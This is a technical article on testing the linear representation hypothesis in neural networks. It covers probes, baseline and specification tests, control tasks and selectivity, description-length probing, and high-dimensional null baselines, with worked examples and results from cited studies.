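# Statistical Tests of the Linear Representation Hypothesis

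## What a claim of linear encoding says, and what can be tested

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is a family of claims about how artificial neural networks store information. In its best-known form, a network encodes a property of its input, such as the sentiment of a film review or the latitude of a city, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. Much of interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, relies on this idea. Researchers fit linear classifiers to internal activity to find what information it holds, add vectors to it to steer a model's behaviour, and break it down into many directions. These methods make most sense if the hypothesis is at least roughly true.

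In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic works on the vectors that a language model assigns to words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The name for this idea, the "linear representation hypothesis", became common only a decade later. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 16 papers using the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. The survey also sorted part of this literature by how each paper uses the hypothesis, and found that dozens of papers assume it to justify a method, while two test it as a statistical hypothesis.

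### A layer with two coordinates

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called an activation. For text, each layer computes one activation per position. A feature is a property of the input that researchers look for in the activations. A probe is a separate, usually small model that they train to predict the feature from an activation. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant.

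Activations in large language models have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose sentences vary in how much they are about cats (c) and how happy they are (s), and the network represents cats by the direction (1, 0) and happiness by the direction (1, 1). The activation is then c·(1, 0) + s·(1, 1) = (c + s, s). A neutral sentence about a cat has the activation (1, 0), a happy sentence without cats has (1, 1), and a happy sentence about a cat has (2, 1).

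Linear probes can recover both features exactly. The happiness probe takes the second coordinate, with weights (0, 1). The cat probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, with weights (1, −1), so it points 45 degrees away from the cat direction. Cats do not affect the second coordinate, but the weight of −1 on it cancels what happiness adds to the first coordinate. A probe along the cat direction would do worse because it would give a happy sentence without cats the full cat score of 1.

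### Versions of the hypothesis

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that most later work cites. A representation is linear if each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The toy layer above fits this definition. The features themselves don't have to be simple, because only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear. Happiness, for example, may be a very complicated function of the words in a sentence. A layer can also hold more features than it has coordinates if their directions interfere with one another only a little, which is called superposition.

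The weak point of the hypothesis is the word "feature". Elhage and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions (any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron) and tentatively settle on the last. They add that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, conceded that the definition had combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thinks the mathematical property matters more. A two-dimensional feature can still have it, so finding one counts against one-dimensionality but not against the rest of the hypothesis.

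Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many features they cover. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated a weak version, that networks represent "some or many" of the features they use as directions, from a strong one, that they represent "all (or the vast majority of)" them this way. Lee and colleagues shorten these to "some" and "all", which makes the strong version easier to refute. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which refutes the claim that all features are one-dimensional directions. It is little evidence against the claim about "the vast majority", which only a census of features could refute, and there is no agreed list of features to count. The weak version is even harder to refute, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not among the "some". Smith originally called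 the weak version well supported, but in later comments on the post he allowed that the uncontroversial evidence shows only that linear directions turn up often, and that inferring "some or many" from this was a bit of a leap.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, divide the hypothesis by the kind of evidence that would support it. They list three readings:

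- Subspace: the differences "woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king" and so on all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can measure the feature, for instance the probability that the next word will be French.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the feature, say from English to French, and leaves other features alone.

Park and colleagues then prove that the readings are connected, starting with measurement. A language model turns its final activation h into probabilities by giving each word w a vector g(w) and making the probability of w proportional to exp(h · g(w)). The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is therefore h · (g(queen) − g(king)), a weighted sum of the coordinates of h. For a single pair of words, this holds in every model of this design, whatever it has learned. The empirical part is the subspace claim that g(queen)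 − g(king) is parallel to g(woman) − g(man). If this holds across all such pairs, one direction measures gender for all of them. Park and colleagues prove a matching result for interventions, in which adding a second vector to the activation raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of French over English.

These proofs depend on the step from activation to word probabilities, so they apply only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which the theorems do not cover.

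### Encoding and decoding

The phrase "linearly represented" can mean two things. Linear encoding means that the activation is formed as a sum of feature directions, each weighted by the value of its feature. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, and Elhage and colleagues state the hypothesis this way. Linear decoding, which is what a linear probe measures, means that the feature can be recovered from the activation by some weighted sum of its coordinates.

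Linear encoding and linear decoding do not imply each other. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider a layer that encodes m features as directions, with at most k of them active for any one input. If the decoder may be any algorithm, on the order of k·log(m/k) coordinates are enough to recover every feature. If the decoder must be linear, the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) coordinates, and on the order of k²·log m are enough. The requirement for a linear decoder thus grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, rather than in proportion to it. A layer with enough coordinates for the first kind of decoder but too few for the second could encode every feature as a direction, yet linear probes would fail to recover them all. Garg and colleagues also construct cases in which a feature's direction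 and its probe are almost at right angles, a much larger angle than the 45 degrees in the cat example.

A feature can be linearly decodable without being linearly encoded. Suppose a feature z runs from −1 to 1 and the activation is (z, z²). A linear probe can recover z perfectly by reading the first coordinate. But the activations lie on a parabola, and doubling z from 0.5 to 1 moves the activation from (0.5, 0.25) to (1, 1) instead of doubling it to (1, 0.5). The encoding becomes linear if we treat z² as a second feature with its own direction, so whether an encoding is linear depends on the choice of features, as Elhage and colleagues warned.

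Neuroscientists met the same problem with brain recordings. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* explains that a decoder can use any activity that correlates with a feature, even if that activity does not explicitly encode it. Decoder weights can also be misleading because, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes, a decoder can give weight to sources that carry no relevant signal if they help cancel noise. The −1 in the cat probe is an example of such a weight.

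Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue from this that a feature direction and a probe are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. The two change differently under a change of coordinates. Suppose we double the second coordinate of the toy layer and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it, so that the network's output stays the same. The happiness direction changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), while the cat probe changes from (1, −1) to (1, −½) and still recovers cats exactly. The angle between the cat and happiness directions widens from 45 to about 63 degrees. Since the change affects the angle but not the probe's accuracy, a test based on angles requires a reason for preferring one set of coordinates.

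### A claim precise enough to test

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. Their replacement is a claim about one feature at a time. It fixes a model, a layer or other location in the model, a distribution of inputs, a feature, a loss function that scores errors, and a tolerance ε. Write h(x) for the activation on input x and y(x) for the true value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if there are weights W and a constant b for which

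average loss of (W·h(x) + b) against y(x) ≤ ε,

where the average runs over the distribution of inputs.

Each item on the list can change the test result. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the pieces on the board as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 per cent errors, only the second description of the board is linearly represented in this network. The choice of inputs can matter as much. The GloVe word vectors scored 75 per cent on one set of "a is to b as c is to what?" questions and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

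The inequality covers only what Lee and colleagues call the formation of a representation, the step from input to activation. Use is a separate claim about the step from activation to output. To test use for a feature that already satisfies the inequality, one intervenes on the activation and checks whether the output changes as it would have if the feature had been different. In the toy layer, one would add (1, 0) to the activation of a sentence without cats and see whether the network goes on to write about cats. Formation does not imply use, because a probe may recover a feature perfectly from activity that no later computation depends on.

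The definition has two weaknesses. First, it treats representation as linear decoding, so the parabola satisfies it, while a layer that encodes its features as directions can fail if it encodes too many. Second, W may be zero, so a constant guess sometimes satisfies it too. If 97 per cent of inputs carry the same label, always answering with that label keeps errors below 5 per cent without using the activation. A low loss is weak evidence unless it is compared with the loss expected from activations that carry no information about the feature.

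### The vocabulary of testing

The inequality concerns an average over all inputs of some kind, but researchers have only a sample, so they use statistical tests to draw conclusions about that average. The researcher provisionally assumes a null hypothesis, which is a precise statement about the data. They then compute a number from the data, called the test statistic, and work out how it would vary from sample to sample if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

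*Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (2023) tests a claim of linear encoding on embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to users of a film-rating system based on their preferences. Grouping the users by gender, age and occupation gives 241 groups, each with an average embedding. The claim is that each average is roughly a sum of three vectors, one for the gender, one for the age band and one for the occupation. The best fit of this kind leaves an error of 17.87. To estimate the error expected by chance, the paper shuffles the attributes among the groups' average embeddings and fits again. The shuffled fits leave errors between 18.90 and 19.56, all higher than the real error, which puts the p-value below 0.01.

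Before looking at the data, the researcher picks a level, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. The level is the probability of a false alarm, which means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. The more tests a study runs, the more false alarms it can expect. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, compared the accuracy of linear probes on image classifiers with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They made 85 comparisons, which at a level of 0.05 would yield about four false alarms even if every probe's true accuracy were 50 per cent. To guard against this, they divided the level by 85.

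The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. Power rises with the amount of data and the size of the effect, and falls with noise. A test with little power seldom rejects the null hypothesis even when it is false, so failing to reject is weak evidence for the null unless we know the test would probably have detected a departure large enough to matter.

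### Two opposite null hypotheses

Tests that bear on linear encoding fall into two families, distinguished by their null hypotheses. In a baseline test, the null hypothesis is that the probe does no better than chance, or that the real pairing of features and activations fits no better than a shuffled one. A researcher who believes in linear encoding hopes to reject this hypothesis. In a specification test, the null hypothesis is that the relation between activation and feature is linear, so rejecting it counts against linear encoding. Statisticians have developed specification tests for decades to check whether a straight-line regression suits their data.

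Lee and colleagues list two papers as statistical tests of the hypothesis, and both use baseline tests. One is by Reizinger and colleagues. In the other, *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) shuffled the pairing of attributes with embeddings, much as in the film-rating case. They found that real pairings of sentences with the concepts they express correlate more strongly than shuffled ones, with p below 0.01. Lee and colleagues correctly object that such tests can reject a particular model of unstructured activations but never establish that the structure is linear. They also object that the tests rest on assumptions about how the data arose, which seems less fair. The distributional assumption they cite from Reizinger and colleagues is part of that paper's theorem and isn't used in the comparison of probe accuracy with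 a coin toss.

A small or noisy dataset makes both baseline and specification tests less likely to reject their null hypotheses. This makes it harder to support the linear claim with a baseline test, so its advocates have a reason to collect more data. In a specification test, it makes evidence against the claim harder to find, and a careless study can "confirm" linearity because it has too little data to detect a curve.

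A baseline test reveals little about linearity. Suppose one coordinate u of a layer carries all the information about a rating y between 0 and 1, the network computes u as the square root of y, and the values of u are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best linear probe predicts y as u − 1/6 and explains 94 per cent of the variance in the ratings. With 200 inputs, a probe fitted to shuffled labels explains about 0.5 per cent on average. The real fit beats every shuffled one, so the baseline test rejects its null hypothesis with the smallest p-value it can return. But the true relation is y = u², and the probe's predictions are too low at both ends of the range and too high in the middle. A specification test that adds u² to the regression removes the error completely and rejects linearity. If the network instead computes u as y itself, the relation is exactly linear, but the baseline test returns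 the same p-value because the real fit again beats every shuffled one.

With plenty of data, and leaving aside the false alarms that the level allows, four simple cases produce every combination of results:

| How the coordinate u relates to the rating y | Baseline test of a linear probe | Specification test |
|---|---|---|
| y = u | rejects | does not reject |
| y = u², with u between 0 and 1 | rejects | rejects |
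| y = u², with u between −1 and 1 | does not reject | rejects |
| no relation | does not reject | does not reject |

In the third case, u determines y completely, but the best straight line is flat because the rising and falling halves of the curve cancel. The last case can mislead anyone who runs only a specification test. If activations are unrelated to the feature, the best prediction of y is the same constant everywhere. A constant is a linear function, so random activations satisfy the null hypothesis of linearity.

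People will disagree about the second case. Its linear probe has a mean squared error of about 0.006, so it meets the survey's inequality at any tolerance above that. The network therefore provides a usable linear readout, even though the coordinate does not grow in proportion to the rating.

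## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well by memorising. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Most English words nearly always have the same tag, so if the activation reveals which word the network is reading, the probe can learn one tag per word from its training data and score well even if the network encodes nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's capacity to memorise by giving it a task it can solve only by memorising a label for each word.

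### How a control task works

The method relies on the difference between a word type, such as "run", and its tokens, which are the individual occurrences of "run" in a text. For part-of-speech tagging it has four steps:

1. For each word type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, using the frequencies that the tags have in real text.
2. Give that tag to every token of the type, whatever the sentence. If the draw for "run" is "adverb", every "run" counts as an adverb.
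3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences and subtract it from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

The random tags follow no rule, so the probe has to memorize the tag for each word type. Its maximum accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word type appeared in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

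Hewitt and Liang built a second control for dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on. The real task is to find the word that a given word depends on. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, which link the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

### The ELMo experiment

The experiment used ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that compute a vector for each word in the light of its sentence. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-made grammatical labels, and about 39,800 of them served for training. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, which involve two words, the counterpart of the linear probe was a bilinear one, which adds up weighted products of the two words'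 coordinates. On ELMo's first layer, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

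In part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the control task. Even the linear probe reproduces 71 per cent of the random tags. It can store them in roughly 46,000 weights, one for each pairing of ELMo's 1,024 coordinates with a tag.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not make the hidden-layer probes more selective on parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. On dependency edges, greater selectivity came with a larger loss of accuracy. After tuning for selectivity, the two-hidden-layer probe still had the highest accuracy, 92.8 against 91.0 for the bilinear probe, but its selectivity was 3.0 against 7.9. Hewitt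 and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a researcher may sometimes prefer the less selective probe.

Selectivity also depends heavily on training settings. Dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 but raised its accuracy on the real task by only 1.4 points.

### Comparing layers

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang asked whether this means that the first layer represents them better. They also included an untrained network, which feeds ELMo's trained word vectors through a layer with random weights. For linear probes, the results were:

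| Activations | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

ELMo's layer 1 is 0.6 points ahead of layer 2 in accuracy but 5.4 points behind in selectivity. The untrained network nearly matches layer 2 in accuracy, and slightly exceeds it with a one-hidden-layer probe (97.1 to 97.0). But layer 2's selectivity is almost 11 points higher than the untrained network's, which suggests that layer 2 has learned something about parts of speech that accuracy alone doesn't show.

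Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity as a clue to the tag, and that word identity is easier to read close to the input. This could explain layer 1's small lead in accuracy. The explanation is plausible, but the selectivity gap is weak evidence for it, because the whole gap comes from control-task accuracy, which differs by 6.0 points between the layers. Control-task accuracy measures how easily a probe can memorise from each layer, not what the probe relied on when it predicted the real tags.

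The reversal is also less clear on dependency edges. The one-hidden-layer probe is more selective on layer 2 than on layer 1 (1.4 against −1.0), but the bilinear probe is slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2). Both probes are more accurate on layer 1 by at least three points.

### Is memorisation a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits that the activation R reveals about the tag T:

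I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before one sees the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, measured in bits, is never smaller than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that loss is never greater than the information the activation carries about the tag. A better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, and a probe that extracts the tags is no different from one that learns the task.

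Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. It gives every word a single tag, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no trained weights. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that memorise words badly, even though learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions as an alternative, which change the representation instead of the labels. A control function c replaces each activation with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word, regardless of its sentence. For labels T and representations R, the gain I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) is the information that context adds. They estimated it for a multilingual version of the language model BERT in eleven languages, with fastText word vectors as the control. For parts of speech, the gain was positive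 in only five languages and was at most 8.8 per cent of the total uncertainty. For dependency labels, it was positive in all eleven and was at most 12.2 per cent.

In Turkish the part-of-speech gain was −4.2 per cent. A true gain cannot be negative, because simplifying an activation never adds information. The estimate was negative because the probe on BERT's activations fell further short of an ideal probe than the probe on the word vectors did. So even this measure depends on how well a particular probe learns from limited data.

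Pimentel and colleagues accept another consequence of the information-theoretic argument, that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT. Two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so a powerful enough probe could recover the sentence from BERT's activations and tag it from scratch. The activations therefore hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that later work study how easily a probe can extract the information.

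Under the linear representation hypothesis, a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates is enough to recover a feature. The restriction to linear probes is therefore part of the claim, and a more expressive probe would test a different one. This justifies using a linear probe here regardless of its selectivity.

The two kinds of control are closely related. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that changing the labels and changing the representations are equivalent if the control is random. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, calls the two criteria almost equivalent, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) says the equivalence holds under idealised assumptions about the randomisation.

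### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, since the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that does not fit this reasoning. Their probe has no separate classifier. They train a short series of vectors placed in front of the input, and the language model GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. They compared this prompting probe with a linear probe and a hidden-layer probe, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters randomly reset.

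The prompting probe had the lowest selectivity of the three, which made it look the most prone to memorising. On the trained network, it scored 94.3 per cent on the real tags and 74.5 on the control, a difference of 19.8 points, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But it learned the least of the three on the random network. It scored only 13.1 per cent on the real tags there, about what one gets by always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.8.

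The control scores on the random network explain the conflict. Control accuracy fell from 74.5 per cent on the trained network to 7.7 on the random one for the prompting probe, and from 48.8 to 35.8 for the linear probe. If it reflected only the probe, it would have stayed the same. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe must tell the words apart, and the activations determine how easy that is. The untrained ELMo network made memorising easier, probably because it kept the trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset the word vectors in their network along with everything else. Selectivity thus describes a probe and a representation together, and a difference in selectivity between two layers or two networks may come from task accuracy or from control accuracy.

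### Description length as a measure of effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much work a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both hold a probe that gives probability p(y | x) to each label, she needs

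−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits,

which is few if the probe predicts well. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message has to cover that cost as well. The total is the description length. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels may predict well, but it is expensive to send.

Voita and Titov compute the total message length in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, with less precision for those that matter little, and then the labels. In the online code, she never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels uncompressed. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next batch. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has every label. If the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, most of the labels take few bits to send.

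They repeated the ELMo experiment with a two-hidden-layer probe. On layer 1, the variational code used 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control tags, and the online code used 96 and 515. The control tags also required a larger probe. After the variational method removed unnecessary units, the two hidden layers had 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the control tags.

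Description length and selectivity differ most clearly on ELMo's word vectors, which take no account of the sentence. The probe scored 93.7 per cent on the real tags and 96.3 per cent on the control, a selectivity of −2.6. The control is easier here because each word always has the same random tag, while its real tag may change with the sentence. The description length is still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267 for the control. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on these vectors. Accuracy was higher on the control for eight of them, but the control had the longer description length for all ten.

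Description length and selectivity also rank the layers differently. The real tags can be encoded in 85 kilobits from layer 1 and 103 from layer 2, so description length favors layer 1. Accuracy did not give a stable ranking, because the order of the two layers changed with the random seed that Voita and Titov used in training.

Description length is the better measure of how easily a probe can extract a feature, and it needs no control task. It still does not test linearity, because a short description length means only that the pattern is easy for that kind of probe to learn, and a simple curve can be as easy to learn as a straight line.

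### Matching the control to the shortcut

Control tasks remain in use. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measure linear decodability by selectivity and track it for twelve linguistic features as two language models train. For numerical features, such as how often one word follows another, they subtract the control task's R², the share of variance explained, from the real task's. They also extend types to word pairs, giving each distinct pair its own random value when the feature describes pairs.

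Selectivity can be misleading when it is computed from R². A probe that has fitted random values may do worse than a constant guess on types it has never seen, which makes its R² negative. Subtracting that negative value makes the selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

Belinkov pointed out that control tasks suit features of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. The general principle is to find the shortcut a probe might take and build labels that only the shortcut can predict. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for chains of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. They took the activation at each position of a chain and inserted it into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation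 "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

Linear probes learned to predict this label on 25 reasoning tasks. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The shortcut here is position. Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could work out the position and predict that position's success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls against this:

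- In the origin control, all activations at a given position get the same random label. A probe can solve it only by recognising positions, just as the original control requires it to recognise words.
- In the within-position control, the real labels change places among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random.

For LLaMA, probes scored 0.62 on the first control and 0.55 on the second, which gives selectivities of 0.22 and 0.28. The second selectivity is more useful because it is evidence against the explanation that the probe only learned success rates by position. If it had, it would have scored about as well on the reshuffled labels as on the real ones.

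A control task is of little use if memorising its labels can't improve a probe's score. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each of 191 multiple-choice questions its own random answer and tests probes on questions that were not in the training set. Since no question appears twice, even a probe with unlimited memory would score only about 25 per cent on the control. The control also draws its four answers with equal probability, while 71 of the real answers are A, so always guessing A would give a selectivity of about 12 points. The selectivities above 25 points that the paper reports for one position are well above this level, but those below 10 for another position are no evidence of any encoding.

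In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from language models. For the control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. Each city is its own type, so a probe cannot use memorised coordinates on held-out cities, and its control error is that of an uninformed guess. This makes the control a useful baseline, but not a measure of memorisation. Instead of subtracting one error from the other, they report the percentage by which the real probe reduces the control error, which was 56 per cent for a linear probe on the larger version of BERT.

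*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) does not use control tasks, because its data split already guards against memorization. Its probes count how often a letter occurs in a word, and no word appears in both the training and the test set, so memorizing the training words does not give a probe the answers for the test words. Where the feature allows such a split, it addresses memorization more directly than subtracting a control score. Some memorization could still help, because "apple" may be in one set and "apples" in the other.

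Control labels can also show that a high score is too easy to get. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could decode an object's colour from six language models, and counted an answer as correct if it was among the probe's top ten guesses. The data had only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning the list of colours. The probes scored at least 0.82 in all six models, but the control probes did as well or better in each.

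### What a high selectivity supports

High selectivity shows that the probe could not have reached its score by memorising arbitrary labels for the chosen types from the given activations. The probe could still have combined other features. Hewitt and Liang found that their hidden-layer probe often mistook "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural proper noun. They suspect that it had separately picked up signs of plurals and of proper nouns and combined them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in its common reading of high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

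High selectivity also does not show that an encoding is linear. In the earlier example, where the rating is y = u² and u runs from 0 to 1, a linear probe explains 94 per cent of the variance. If the inputs are a thousand words and each gets a random rating instead, the probe explains almost none, because a linear function of one coordinate cannot fit a thousand random values. The selectivity is therefore about 0.94 even though the relation is curved, compared with about 1 if y = u.

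Low selectivity is not evidence against linearity. Suppose a layer gives each of a thousand words its own coordinate, and one further coordinate is 1 for nouns and 0 for all other words. A linear probe can identify the nouns and can also reproduce any random labelling of the words, using one weight for each word, both with 100 per cent accuracy. Selectivity is therefore zero, even though the layer encodes nouns along their own direction.

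Linear probes tend to have high selectivity because they have less capacity to memorise, which is a property of the probes and not of the representation. The accuracy gap between linear and nonlinear probes on the real task is more direct evidence of whether the representation is linear.

Selectivity is also only a difference between two scores, with no null distribution or threshold, and Hewitt and Liang report a single value for each probe. This hardly matters for a difference of 26 points on tens of thousands of words, but it does for the −0.7 and 1.9 on dependency edges, where a few common words make up a large share of the tokens and another draw of the random rules might change the sign.

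A researcher can supply the missing distribution by drawing the control labels many times and training a new probe on each draw. The share of control scores that equal or exceed the real score then gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that the real labels are no easier to learn than random ones. Selectivity then becomes a baseline test, closely related to tests with shuffled labels. The test requires a fair number of draws. Liétard and colleagues used ten, which cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, under the usual convention of counting the real labelling among the draws.

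Sometimes the gap between real and control probes is so wide that the p-value adds little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated its control with ten shuffles over three trained models. On a task that tracked whether a count was odd or even, the average control accuracies stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent. Mehrafarin and Konstas report a closer case. They found positive within-position selectivity for all 50 of their main probes, but the smallest value was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causal judgement. That probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.053 across the five subsets of questions on which they tested it.

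## Null baselines from chance, shuffled labels and random networks

A probe's score is evidence of encoding only if it exceeds the score that the same analysis gives when the encoding is absent. This null baseline can be surprisingly high because activations have thousands of coordinates, and in that many dimensions even noise shows some of the patterns that researchers look for.

### What high dimension gives for free

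With enough coordinates, a linear probe can fit any labels at all. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of ways to label N points as positive or negative so that a hyperplane separates the two groups. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it for hyperplanes through the origin. A probe with a constant term can use any hyperplane, and *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) shows that the constant acts as one extra dimension. With d coordinates and a constant, the number of separable labellings is

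2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The points must be in general position. In a plane, this means that no three of them lie on a line.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

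Activations in large language models commonly have 4,096 coordinates. For 4,097 points in that space, the sum includes every term from C(4096, 0) to C(4096, 4096) and equals 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. Doubling it gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁷, the number of possible labellings, so a linear probe can reach 100 per cent accuracy on 4,097 training inputs whatever their labels are. With one more input, all but two labellings are still separable.

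The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) uses Cover's theorem to derive that the expected maximum number of separable points is twice the dimension, which here is 2 × 4,097 = 8,194. The probability that a random labelling is separable drops sharply around that number, from about 98 per cent for 8,000 points to exactly 50 per cent for 8,194 and about 1 per cent for 8,400.

Linear regression can also fit random labels. If 10,000 inputs receive random ratings, an ordinary linear regression on 4,096 coordinates explains about 41 per cent of the variance in its training data. A good fit to training data is therefore not evidence that a network encodes the rated property, and researchers need to score probes on held-out inputs, where a probe trained on random labels does no better than guessing.

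Real activations may not be in general position, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable in that case. For example, no probe can give different labels to two inputs with identical activations. But activations that only lie close to a smaller subspace can still be in general position. The full count then applies, although the probe may need very large weights.

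High dimension also makes random directions almost orthogonal. If we choose coordinates so that the first of two random directions lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the second unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95 per cent of random pairs meet at an angle between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees.

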